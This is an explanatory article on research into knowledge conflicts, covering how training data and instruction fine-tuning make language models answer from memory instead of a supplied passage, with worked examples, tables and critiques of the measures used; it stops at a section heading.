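# How training examples teach language models to answer from memory instead of the supplied context

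## Answering from the supplied text or from memory

A language model can answer a question from the text supplied with it or from information stored in the model's weights during training. The two sources usually agree, and when they do, the answer alone does not show which one the model used.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Afghanistan and pastes in an encyclopedia entry on Kabul. The model answers "Kabul", as it would have without the entry. The user then asks the same question with a fictional passage that Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) use as a test in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. In the passage, an earthquake in 2030 has largely destroyed Kabul, and the Afghan government has moved the capital to Herat. The model can now answer "Herat" from the passage or "Kabul" from memory, and which it gives depends partly on the examples in its later training. Many of those examples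 pair a question with a passage that the model doesn't need in order to answer. Goyal and colleagues found that during such training, models first follow the passage more often and then less often.

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model has stored in its weights (its parameters) and can state without any supplied text. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) represents a piece of this knowledge as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, a model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" holds the triple (Paris, capital of, France). *Context* is the text that comes with a question or instruction, such as a passage, a table or a retrieved document. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another. Experimenters create one by swapping the object for another of the same type, so that the prompt reads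 "Paris is the capital of Italy". Conflicts also arise outside experiments. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) gives updated information as a common cause, where a document reflects changes in the world since the model's training ended.

A passage can conflict only with facts the model has stored, so an experimenter must first find out which facts those are. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) asks the question without the passage and takes a correct answer as proof. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) more strictly count a fact as stored only if the model gives the same answer to several rewordings of the question and also rejects the contrary answer, because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no prompt asserts. They treat the resulting set as a lower bound on what the model has stored.

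*Context reliance* is how often a model gives the context's answer under a knowledge conflict. Goyal and colleagues measure it by checking whether the model's output contains the context's answer, and they check separately for the remembered answer. An output may contain both answers or neither, so the two rates need not add up to 100%, and one can fall without an equal rise in the other.

### What instruction fine-tuning trains

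A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question in many unhelpful ways. *Instruction fine-tuning* is further training on pairs of instructions and desired responses. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compares a dozen public instruction datasets, whose prompts differ considerably in length. In Flan V2, a collection built from older language-processing datasets, prompts average 356 tokens (words or pieces of words) and responses average 31. In Alpaca, whose responses came from an OpenAI model, prompts average 28 tokens and responses average 65.

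The training itself is next-token prediction, the same exercise as in pretraining, except that only the response counts. Let $P_i$ be the prompt of example $i$, including any context, and let $R_i$ be its response, with tokens $r_{i,1}, r_{i,2}, \dots$ The conventional loss, as Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write it in slightly different notation, is

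$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta\left(r_{i,j} \mid P_i,\, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a token, and $|R_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Training lowers the loss by making the desired tokens more probable. The sum leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model receives them as input but isn't penalised for predicting them badly. Training therefore strengthens the model's use of a passage only to the extent that using it makes the response more probable.

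Chatterjee and colleagues argue that leaving the prompt out of the training loss is often a poor choice. They fine-tuned five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of weights for prompt tokens and response tokens. The conventional setting did not give the best average score on five general benchmarks for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, since it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, picked on the benchmark scores themselves. None of the benchmarks measured knowledge conflicts, so the study doesn't show whether putting some weight on the prompt would make a model follow a passage that contradicts its memory.

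### Teacher forcing

The formula also scores each response token as if all the earlier tokens were correct, even if the model would have written different ones. This is called *teacher forcing*. When the model is in use, it has no correct response to follow, so it continues from its own output. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on distinguishing these two situations, because the correct earlier tokens can reveal the later ones.

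Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate this with a small puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and one reaches a goal. The prompt lists all the connections, and the response lists the points along the correct path. Only the first step out of the centre requires the model to work out which path reaches the goal. After that, each point has only one onward connection, and during training the model is given the correct previous point, so it can simply look up the next one. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but stopped tapping its hoof in response to involuntary cues from its trainer. Learning these easy later steps does little to help the model learn the first one. The models they trained failed on new puzzles of the same kind, although anyone can solve them by tracing the path back from the goal.

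In the puzzle, the shortcut bypasses planning but still uses the prompt. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which the revealed tokens make the context itself redundant. An instruction asks for the five players with the most goals from a given country, and the context is the country's name. The model needs the context to name the first player. Once training has revealed that player, the model can infer the country and name the other four from memory. Most of the response therefore trains recall, even though the example appears to train the model to read the context. In use, the model has to produce the first name unaided, and the training signal for that token is insufficient, which is an instance of a general problem described in *Looking beyond the next token* (2025).

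### Examples that need their context and examples that do not

Goyal and colleagues sort training examples by whether the model needs a supplied context to predict the target response. In a *context-critical example*, the response is improbable for the model unless it reads the context. Their example is a request to rank players by a table of scores that appears only in the prompt. A *non-context-critical example* also has a context, but the model can largely predict the response without it, either because it has already stored the fact or because teacher forcing shows it earlier words of the response that reveal the answer. For instance, a prompt might ask which country Lionel Messi plays for and include an overview of his career, when the model already knows the country. A *recall-only example* has no context and asks for a fact from memory. Only about 30% of the examples in Alpaca have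 an input context, and many of the rest are recall-only.

Anyone can spot a recall-only example from its format. Separating the other two takes a measurement, and the one that Goyal and colleagues use is the *perplexity* of the target response with the context removed. If $q$ is the prompt without its context,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(R \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j} \log p_\theta\left(r_j \mid q,\, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1}\right)\right)$$

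A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 20 means that it is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The formula conditions each prediction on the earlier response tokens (teacher forcing), so the perplexity also reflects what those tokens reveal about the next one. Goyal and colleagues ranked the examples by perplexity and dropped the lowest quarter to obtain a context-critical subset. Because this cutoff is relative to the dataset, the method would drop a quarter of the examples even if every passage were indispensable.

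A minimal pair from the paper shows what the test detects. One passage reads "Emmy loved playing violin in free time", and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The other example is identical except that Einstein replaces Emmy. Einstein is well known for playing the violin, while Emmy could be anyone. The probabilities in the following table are illustrative, not measurements, and treat "violin" as a single token. The losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

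| Question | Probability of "violin" with the passage | Without it | Loss with the passage | Without it | Loss that the passage saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What instrument did Emmy play? | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| What instrument did Einstein play? | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Without the passage, the perplexity is 20 for Emmy and 1.25 for Einstein. Ignoring the passage would increase the loss almost 25 times as much on the first question as on the second. The second example therefore provides little training signal for reading the passage. Its loss can fall by the same 0.12 nats whether the model learns to use the passage or becomes more confident in what it already remembers.

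Whether an example is context-critical depends on the model as well as the text. A smaller model that had never learned about Einstein's hobby might give "violin" a probability of 0.1 without the passage. The passage would then lower its loss by 2.20 nats, and the example would be context-critical for that model. A list of context-critical examples drawn up with one model may therefore be wrong for another. For the same reason, Sun and colleagues had to build a separate test set for each of the six models they studied. The largest number of questions survived their check for stored knowledge with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model. An example's category can also change during training, since a model that trains on the Emmy example may memorise that Emmy plays the violin.

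The test can also misclassify examples. Perplexity averages over the whole response, and *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* argues that it fails to track how well models handle long texts because this averaging hides the few tokens that depend on them. Suppose the response about Emmy has ten tokens, starting with "violin", and the other nine have a probability of 0.9 with or without the passage. The perplexity without the passage drops from 20 to about 1.5, close to Einstein's, although the model needs the passage just as much as before to predict "violin". The test can also make the opposite error when a response is improbable without the passage and nearly as improbable with it, for instance because its wording is odd. It would class such an example as context-critical even though the passage hardly helps. Comparing the loss with and without the passage,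 as in the table, would catch this second error but would require another pass through the data.

### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is *faithful* if it follows the context and *true* if it matches the real world. With the invented passage about Afghanistan, "Herat" is faithful but false, and "Kabul" is true but unfaithful. *Conflicts in Texts* defines "hallucination" to include departures from either real-world facts or the given input, so the word blurs this distinction. Fixing one kind of error can make the other worse.

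Users need faithfulness from a summary, which should report what a document claims even where the document is wrong, and from answers about a price list or contract newer than the model. Truth matters more when the text is unreliable. A search may return a mistaken page, or an attacker may plant instructions in one, and Sun and colleagues warn that following context blindly makes a model more vulnerable to such attacks. In one of their examples, a passage on toothache recommends sandpaper for the decayed part of the tooth and a few drops of motor oil for the pain. A model answered from this passage, as the task required, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. This broke the grading instructions, though someone with a toothache would probably want the advice rejected. In a check on 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators less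 (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of 0.79) than they agreed with each other (0.90).

The same study shows that a model can follow the passage even when told to answer from memory, and can fall back on memory when told to use the passage. Sun and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them in some tasks to use only the passage and in others only their own knowledge. On the memory tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored knowledge. Its score fell to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but only to 71.8% when the contradictory passage was implausible. On the passage tasks, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradictory passage than with one that agreed with its stored knowledge.

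Whether a high score for context reliance is good therefore depends on the task, and Goyal and colleagues note that the best balance varies with the application. Minder, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, treat this balance as a trade-off that a model has to make with every prediction, and look for a way to set it deliberately. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls the question of when context should override memory underexplored. Her group found that altered passages swayed models most easily on facts that never change and least on facts that change regularly, which is roughly the reverse of what a user with an up-to-date document would want.

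Augenstein also reports that conflicts between passage and memory are rare in text that a search retrieves, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. A low score on such a test is therefore limited evidence about everyday use. But when the passage and the model's memory agree, the answer doesn't show whether the model used the passage, so researchers who want to measure context reliance still have to invent passages that contradict the model's memory.

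## Question-answering models trained on unreliable passages, 2021 to 2022

Writing such passages by hand is slow, so Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated it in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They studied question-answering systems in which a *retriever* searches a collection of documents for a relevant passage and a *reader*, a language model, writes the answer from the question and the passage. Their main reader was T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google Search.

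This training was narrower than instruction fine-tuning because it covered one task with short answers. Each question came with the passage the retriever ranked highest, and the model was trained to give the dataset's answer whether or not the passage contained it. This flaw was standard practice at the time.

### Entity substitution and the memorization ratio

One question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. Its passage begins "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917", and the answer is Germany. *Entity substitution* turns this into a knowledge conflict in five steps:

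1. Software that recognises names and numbers labels the answer as a location. The procedure discards questions whose answer is not a person, date, number, organisation or location.
2. It picks another location at random from the answers to other questions in the dataset, in this case Taiwan.
3. It replaces every mention of Germany in the passage with Taiwan.
4. Taiwan becomes the correct answer, while the question stays the same.
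5. The reader answers once with the original passage and once with the altered one. Only questions that it answered correctly with the original passage count.

In this example the reader still answered "Germany". Let $p_o$ be the share of counted questions on which the reader gives the original answer despite the altered passage, and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute. The *memorization ratio* is

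$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The formula leaves out any other answer. A reader that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 29%. A reader with shares of 2%, 5% and 93% has the same ratio, although it hardly ever follows the passage. The share $p_s$ is therefore a closer measure of context reliance than the ratio.

The reader trained on Natural Questions often gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute. It rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it gave the original at most about 20% of the time. Longpre and colleagues sorted 40 of the remaining answers by hand. Nearly half were invented and appeared nowhere in the passage. Another fifth were variants of the original or the substitute that failed the strict matching rule, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros".

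### Model size and passage quality

The ratio increased steeply with model size. On questions from the training set, and on new questions whose answers also occurred in that set, it rose from under 15% for the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest. On questions whose answers never occurred in training, it was much lower but also rose in the largest models.

Part of this trend may arise because small models have memorized fewer facts. A model is tested only on questions it answers correctly with the original passage, but it can find those answers in the passage without having memorized them. It then has no remembered answer to give when the passage changes. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by testing only questions that all five of its pretrained models could answer without a passage.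 The November 2022 preprint still concluded that larger models are more likely to ignore the context, although the published version says only that they "may".

A later replication supports the cautious wording. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models and found a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the rate of remembered answers, with large differences between model families. When tested without conflicting context, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so their low rate of remembered answers about books doesn't show that they relied on the supplied context.

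Longpre and colleagues then changed only the passages used in training. They trained readers on passages further down the retriever's ranking, which contain the answer less often than its first choice. They used two retrievers, one that compares learned numerical representations of texts and one that counts shared words. With both, the memorization ratio rose as the training passages contained the answer less often. Training on "gold" passages, which human annotators had picked out as containing the answer, lowered the ratio. They tested every reader on the same gold passages and altered versions of them, so the difference must come from training.

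Longpre and colleagues concluded more broadly that common reader models are unlikely to trust retrieved text over memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that readers given many retrieved passages at once rely heavily on them, especially when paired with a good retriever. This contradicts the general conclusion but agrees with the finding about passage quality.

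### Altered passages as training data

Gold passages are expensive, so Longpre and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction. For each training example whose retrieved passage contained the answer, they added a copy that replaced the answer with a substitute in both the passage and the target. These copies enlarged the training set by 25%. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of exactly correct answers with unaltered passages.

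| Test questions | Memorization ratio before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New questions, answer seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New questions, answer not seen in training | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

The fall in the ratio is weaker evidence than the accuracy gains, because the same procedure produced the test passages and the added training passages, so a model could do well by learning to handle that kind of passage. The gains of 7.1 points on unseen answers and 4.4 points on NewsQA are more convincing because those passages were unaltered. Accuracy fell by 6 points on the training questions, as expected of a model that no longer repeats the answers it learned there. This was the start of counterfactual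 augmentation, which later researchers extended to general instruction data.

### Targets that the passage does not support

Li and colleagues count a training passage as relevant only if it logically entails the answer, so containing the right word isn't enough. A passage about the Beatles may mention England, but it doesn't show who won the 1966 World Cup. If the training answer is still "England", the model can lower its loss only by recalling or memorising the fact, because an answer based on the passage will probably be wrong.

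TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages found by search, contains many passages that don't support the answers they are paired with. Li and colleagues checked a small sample by hand to estimate how many of these passages there were under different filters. They then used altered passages to measure how much models rely on the context, which they call *controllability*. None of the four training sets in the table contains counterfactual passages.

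| Training data | Unsupported TriviaQA passages | Controllability, PaLM 62B | Controllability, T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, dataset's answer as target throughout | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| TriviaQA passages must contain the answer | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter filter for entailment | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| TriviaQA removed | 0% | 52% | 69% |

The two middle rows differ only in the filter. Between them, controllability rises by 13 points in PaLM, a larger Google model, but by only 3 in T5. All results come from single runs, so the difference in T5 could be chance. The other comparisons are less clean because moving from the first row to the second also changes the targets for irrelevant passages, and the last row drops an entire dataset.

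Li and colleagues propose a correction, *knowledge-aware fine-tuning*, that mixes four kinds of example. The target is the dataset's answer when the passage is relevant, and the altered answer when the passage has been altered. When the passage is irrelevant or missing, the target is the answer the pretrained model gives without a passage, even if it is wrong, so that training never teaches the model a new fact alongside a passage that doesn't state it. The target also includes a label, such as "from context" or "irrelevant context", so that the model reports which source it should have used.

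Li and colleagues used T5 to generate plausible wrong answers for the altered passages. For example, one passage reports that the Warsaw Pact dissolved at a meeting in Hungary. T5 generated "Russia" as the wrong answer, and the researchers replaced every mention of Hungary with Russia.

The training mix includes irrelevant passages because a model that learns only to trust passages may copy from useless ones. Li and colleagues tested this with questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0 that annotators had marked as unanswerable from the passage. Models trained only on relevant passages did worst. Removing the altered examples from the mix severely lowered controllability, and removing the irrelevant ones did the same to resistance to useless passages.

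After fine-tuning on the full mix, the largest PaLM followed altered passages 24 times as often as after conventional fine-tuning, which means the conventionally trained model followed them at most about 4% of the time. When asked the same questions without a passage, the largest PaLM gave the invented answer 0.7% of the time after training, compared with 0.6% before, so the models had not simply learned the false answers.

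### A contextual answer and a parametric answer

*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2023), circulated in the same month, trained T5 to give two answers, one from the passage (the contextual answer) and one from memory (the parametric answer). Its example question asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The original passage lists Ukraine's neighbours, and the altered version begins with "Brazil" instead of "Ukraine". For the altered version, the contextual answer should be "Brazil" and the parametric answer "Ukraine". If the passage is missing or comes from an unrelated text, the contextual answer should be "unanswerable" and the parametric answer should still be "Ukraine".

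The table gives results for the 11-billion-parameter model. "Empty and random" refers to the examples with a missing or unrelated passage.

| Training examples | Answers per question | Contextual accuracy, original passage | Contextual accuracy, altered passage | Both answers identical, altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1 | 79.3% | 66.8% | – |
| Original and altered | 1 | 80.7% | 79.6% | – |
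| All kinds | 1 | 78.3% | 85.0% | – |
| Original and altered | 2 | 80.4% | 76.9% | 92.5% |
| Original, empty and random | 2 | 80.2% | 64.6% | 99.7% |
| All kinds | 2 | 78.1% | 84.9% | 18.5% |

When training included every kind of example, asking for a second answer made almost no difference to the first. But the two-answer format didn't separate the sources by itself. A model trained on original and altered passages still gave the same answer twice in 92.5% of conflicts, and only the full mix of examples reduced this to 18.5%. The full mix was also necessary for recognising unrelated passages. The two-answer model correctly answered "unanswerable" for 99.5% of them when trained on the full mix, but for only 35.6% when trained without altered examples.

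Even then, the passage affected the second, parametric answer, which should have come only from the model's memory. Neeman and colleagues found that this answer was correct 44.7% of the time with an altered passage and 31.1% with no passage. The model may have learned to use hints that the alteration left behind. It also mixed up the two sources in both directions. Given an altered passage about the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave the substitute, Robert Remak, as both answers. Given a table that named Ben Savage as the star of *Pirates of the Caribbean*, it answered "Johnny Depp" twice.

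When the model answered from memory, it was often repeating answers from fine-tuning instead of using knowledge from pretraining. Its accuracy without a passage dropped from 31.1% to 7.4% on questions whose answers did not occur in the fine-tuning data.

### Unsupported passages and redundant passages

A training example can fail to teach a model to use the passage in two ways. The target may be *unsupported*, meaning that it doesn't follow from the passage, as in the example about the Beatles and the World Cup. The passage may also be *redundant* because it supports a target the model can already produce from memory, as in the non-context-critical example about Einstein's violin. Redundant passages occur even in a dataset with no labelling errors.

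A simplified model makes the difference visible. Suppose a model answers from the passage with probability $w$ and from memory with probability $1-w$. Let $c$ be the chance that the passage leads to the target and $m$ the chance that memory does. The loss on one example, and the push that training gives to $w$, are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(wc + (1-w)m\big), \qquad -\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dw} = \frac{c-m}{wc+(1-w)m}$$

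A positive value makes the model use the passage more, and a negative value makes it use memory more. The numbers below are illustrative, with $w = 0.5$.

| Kind of example | $c$ | $m$ | Push on $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage needed and sufficient | 0.90 | 0.05 | +1.79 |
| Redundant passage | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| Unsupported target | 0.02 | 0.30 | −1.75 |
| Altered passage, altered target | 0.90 | 0.01 | +1.96 |

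When the passage doesn't support the target answer, training teaches the model to rely less on the passage. When the passage contains an answer the model already remembers, training has almost no effect on that reliance, but reduces it if the model comes to remember the answer more reliably than it reads it. Training on passages altered to give a different answer counteracts both problems, because answering from memory then fails to match the target.

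Filters don't have this double effect. An entailment check removes unsupported targets but leaves every redundant passage in place. The perplexity test of Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, keeps unsupported targets that the model doesn't know.

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 mainly concern unsupported targets. Longpre and colleagues varied how often passages contained the answer, and Li and colleagues varied how often passages entailed it. A result from Neeman and colleagues hints at a remaining problem. The first model in their table trained only on gold passages, yet its accuracy was 12.5 points lower with altered passages than with the originals. A few gold passages lack the answer, but probably too few to explain the gap. Redundant passages or a defect in the altered passages could explain it.

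### Incomplete substitutions

Entity substitution replaces the answer wherever its name appears and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. Li and colleagues give the example of a passage about Roger Waters in which "The Rolling Stones" has replaced "Pink Floyd". The altered text says that Waters reunited with his Rolling Stones bandmates Mason, Wright and David Gilmour, who were all members of Pink Floyd. A model that answers "Pink Floyd" may have ignored the passage, or it may have inferred the answer from the bandmates' names. The memorization ratio counts both cases as answering from memory. The altered passage about Brazil has the same problem, since Brazil doesn't border Poland or Belarus.

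Longpre and colleagues had people grade between 80 and 100 examples of each kind, and the graders judged 84% of the substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original answers. They marked the expected answer in 82% of altered passages and 91% of originals, so a perfect score on the altered test is unrealistic even for a careful person. When the researchers replaced numbers or dates with names, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. Such a replacement could make a passage say that an event happened in "the United Nations", which few people would want the model to repeat.

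*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) tested the role of coherence directly. Models resisted passages with a substituted name but readily followed passages that a model had written from scratch around the false answer. The paper presents this as a contradiction of the 2021 conclusion. It is at least a serious restriction, because much of the apparent reliance on memory disappeared once the passages made sense. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, and the probability of the context's answer rose in all 31 of their models, by a median of 0.19 and a range of 0.01 to 0.57.

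Coherence may not be the only reason. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model followed the false statement in 29% of its answers, but in 93% when an unrelated paragraph about plant cells separated the statement from the question. In some other model families, the same paragraph lowered that share.

More substitution does not always make a test harder. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in documents that models had to reason about. Accuracy fell as the share approached half, then partly recovered as the documents became entirely fictional. A half-altered document leaves familiar names in false relations to one another, as does a single substitution.

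Incoherence can also distort the measurement in the other direction. After training on the full mix, the two-answer model of Neeman and colleagues scored higher on altered passages (84.9%) than on the originals (78.1%). They suspect that it had learned to recognise altered passages by their slightly unnatural wording. If so, its score overstates how well it would follow a well-written document that contradicts its memory. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) still used the 2021 substitution procedure to build its own test of knowledge conflicts, and treated the substitute as the only right answer.

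## Context reliance rises and then falls during instruction tuning

Goyal and colleagues built new tests to avoid some of these faults. They also measured context reliance repeatedly during instruction fine-tuning, whereas the earlier studies had compared models after training. When the context contradicted the models' memory, the models at first followed it more often, but long before training ended they started to follow it less. Goyal and colleagues call this rise and fall *context-parametric inversion*.

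The researchers had expected context reliance only to rise, because instruction datasets contain many requests that a model can fulfil only by reading the supplied text, such as adding up the price of a trip from an itinerary. To explain the fall, they removed one suspected cause after another from the training data and checked whether the fall disappeared.

### Models, training data and checkpoints

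Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained open-weight models with about seven billion parameters each: Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Each run used one of three instruction datasets and lasted up to two *epochs*, or passes through the training data. Alpaca contains single instructions with responses, UltraChat contains longer synthetic conversations, and TULU is a mixture that Wang and colleagues assembled from other public datasets. The paper shows curves for six of the nine pairings of model and dataset. The evidence is broadest for Llama2-7B, which appears with all three datasets. Pythia-6.9B appears with TULU and Alpaca, and Mistral-7B appears only with UltraChat.

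The researchers tested the model on knowledge conflicts every 50 training steps. They tracked its general progress with the average score on four standard benchmarks: GSM8k (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (reasoning) and SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage). They left out GSM8k for Alpaca because training on Alpaca doesn't improve the GSM8k score.

The researchers also used the benchmarks to choose the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. They tried 0.0001 and 0.00001 and kept whichever gave the higher benchmark average. A developer who had never thought about knowledge conflicts might well choose it the same way. The fall in context reliance is therefore unlikely to come from a badly chosen setting that damages the model in general.

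### Biographies, world facts and quotations

The study's main tests are three sets of knowledge conflicts.

| Test set | Material | Example question | Context's answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF_Bio | Altered biographies of 500 real people | Which artist made the *Mona Lisa*? | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| CF_World_Facts | 400 questions about fictional passages written with ChatGPT | Which country did Iraq invade in 1990, leading to the Gulf War? | Qatar | Kuwait |
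| CF_Quotes | Well-known sayings with a prescribed last word | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |

Longpre and colleagues' substitution test sometimes left passages inconsistent because its name-recognition software missed a mention of the original answer. Goyal and colleagues therefore gave all their biographies a similar structure, so that a simple program could replace names and other details reliably. For the world facts, they had ChatGPT write whole passages, because *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* had shown that models follow coherent passages more readily. They considered that paper's own passages too easy, because most put the answer near the beginning, so they varied the answer's position in their own.

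CF_Quotes is an existing task called Memo Trap, from a collection of tasks on which larger models can do worse than smaller ones. It has no passage. The instruction supplies the required word, and the model's memory of a saying supplies a different one. The task tests whether the fall in context reliance extends beyond question answering to plain instructions that ask for something unusual.

The new passages still contain some of the old faults. The biography of "Enrico Fermi" says he was born in Vinci in 1452, worked in Milan under Ludovico Sforza and painted *The Last Supper*. A model could infer Leonardo from these details, just as it could infer Pink Floyd from the names of Roger Waters's bandmates. The passage on the Gulf War first mentions "Iraq's invasion of Kuwait" as the widely recognised cause and then names Qatar as the country Iraq invaded, so both answers appear in the text.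 Such items make a single score, such as 60%, hard to interpret. They are less of a problem when measuring changes in the score, because the items are the same at every checkpoint.

Goyal and colleagues define *counterfactual accuracy* as the share of outputs that contain the context's answer, and *parametric accuracy* as the share that contain the remembered answer. Outputs with neither answer lower both scores, but the memorization ratio excludes them.

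The measures look for a name in the output and don't check what the output asserts. Asked for the capital of Afghanistan, a model might write "After the earthquake destroyed Kabul, the government moved the capital to Herat". This answer follows the passage completely, yet it raises both accuracies because it names both cities. Longer answers are also more likely to contain either name, so a change in the usual answer length during training could move both curves slightly even if the model kept using the same source.

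### The rise and fall in numbers

When Goyal and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on TULU, counterfactual accuracy on the world facts rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training and then gradually declined. On the quotations it rose from 40% to 70% before declining, and on the biographies it also rose and then declined. Meanwhile, the average score on the four benchmarks kept improving.

Part of the rise in counterfactual accuracy may come simply from the model learning to answer the question, which a pretrained model may not do. The fall is harder to explain this way, because by then the model had learned to answer and its benchmark scores were still rising.

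In another example from the paper, context reliance in Llama2-7B rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Tests run only before and after training would have shown a gain of about 5 points and missed the much larger rise and fall in between.

Goyal and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in October 2024 and gave a talk on it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, under the subtitle "Why Instruction Finetuning May Not Actually Improve Context Reliance". The final version of April 2025 changed "May Not Actually Improve" to "Can Worsen". The older wording better describes the curve that runs from 30% to 60% to 35%, since training as a whole left context reliance about where it started. The new wording accurately describes the later part of training, when context reliance fell from its peak.

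Developers often keep the version of a model that scores best on standard benchmarks. Here the benchmark average was still rising after context reliance had peaked, so they would keep a version that follows the context less than an earlier one did. The benchmark scores also don't show this decline. MMLU tests recall directly. SQuAD requires reading, but its passages generally agree with the facts, so a model that switches to answering from memory can still get many of its questions right.

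### Full fine-tuning and explicit instructions

Most of the runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Because LoRA affects how much a model learns and forgets, it could have caused the fall in context reliance. Goyal and colleagues repeated the training of Llama2-7B on TULU, this time updating all the weights, and found the same pattern.

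The researchers also considered whether the test prompt caused the drop in context reliance. The standard prompt labels the passage as background and includes the question, without specifying which source to use. If the passage credits the *Iliad* to a poet named Johannes Kepler, a model that still answers "Homer" might be doing what most users would want. The researchers added "Answer the question based on the input context only", which makes Kepler the only acceptable answer, but context reliance fell by a similar amount. Presenting the task as reading comprehension also made little difference.

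These results count against the explanation that context reliance falls because fine-tuning teaches a model to favor true statements and so reject false passages. Such a model should still report what a passage contains when told to use only that passage. The quotations also count against this explanation, because the trained model increasingly failed to write "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" even though the user explicitly asked for it and it is no less true than the usual version.

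The paper also includes two conversations with 2024 OpenAI models that were instructed to rely on a supplied article. o1-mini answered "Kahlo" although the article had "Klimt", and GPT-4o answered "thymine" although the article had "guanine". Two selected conversations can't show how common the error was or whether instruction fine-tuning caused it. Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that finished models fall back on memory despite such instructions, because they measured this over whole test sets.

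### Overfitting and forgetting

A model *overfits* when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones, typically after seeing the same examples many times. Goyal and colleagues reject overfitting as the explanation because context reliance on the quotations peaked well before the end of the first epoch, while the model was still training on new examples. Benchmark scores were also rising, and overfitting would be expected to lower them.

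The researchers also reject *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of an existing skill while a model trains on something else. They argue that forgetting produces a steady decline on tasks unrelated to the training data, whereas context reliance first increased and the benchmark scores kept improving. This argument is weaker, because a gain and a steady loss can add up to a rise followed by a fall. Suppose that a model gives a usable answer to 45% of the questions before training, 98% early in training and 99% at the end. Suppose also that the share of its usable answers that follow the passage declines steadily from 90% to 85% to 70%. Its counterfactual accuracy is the product of the two:

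| Stage | Usable answers | Usable answers that follow the passage | Counterfactual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 90% | 41% |
| Early in training | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| End of training | 99% | 70% | 69% |

These numbers are invented, but they resemble the early part of the curve for the world facts, even though the model in the table becomes less likely to follow the passage from the very start of training. The benchmarks might not reveal this decline, since none of the four tests whether a model follows a false passage. The shape of the curve alone therefore can't rule out forgetting. Changing the training data provides better evidence. If fine-tuning on any examples made the model forget how to follow a false passage, the choice of examples shouldn't matter much.

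### Facts shared by training and test data

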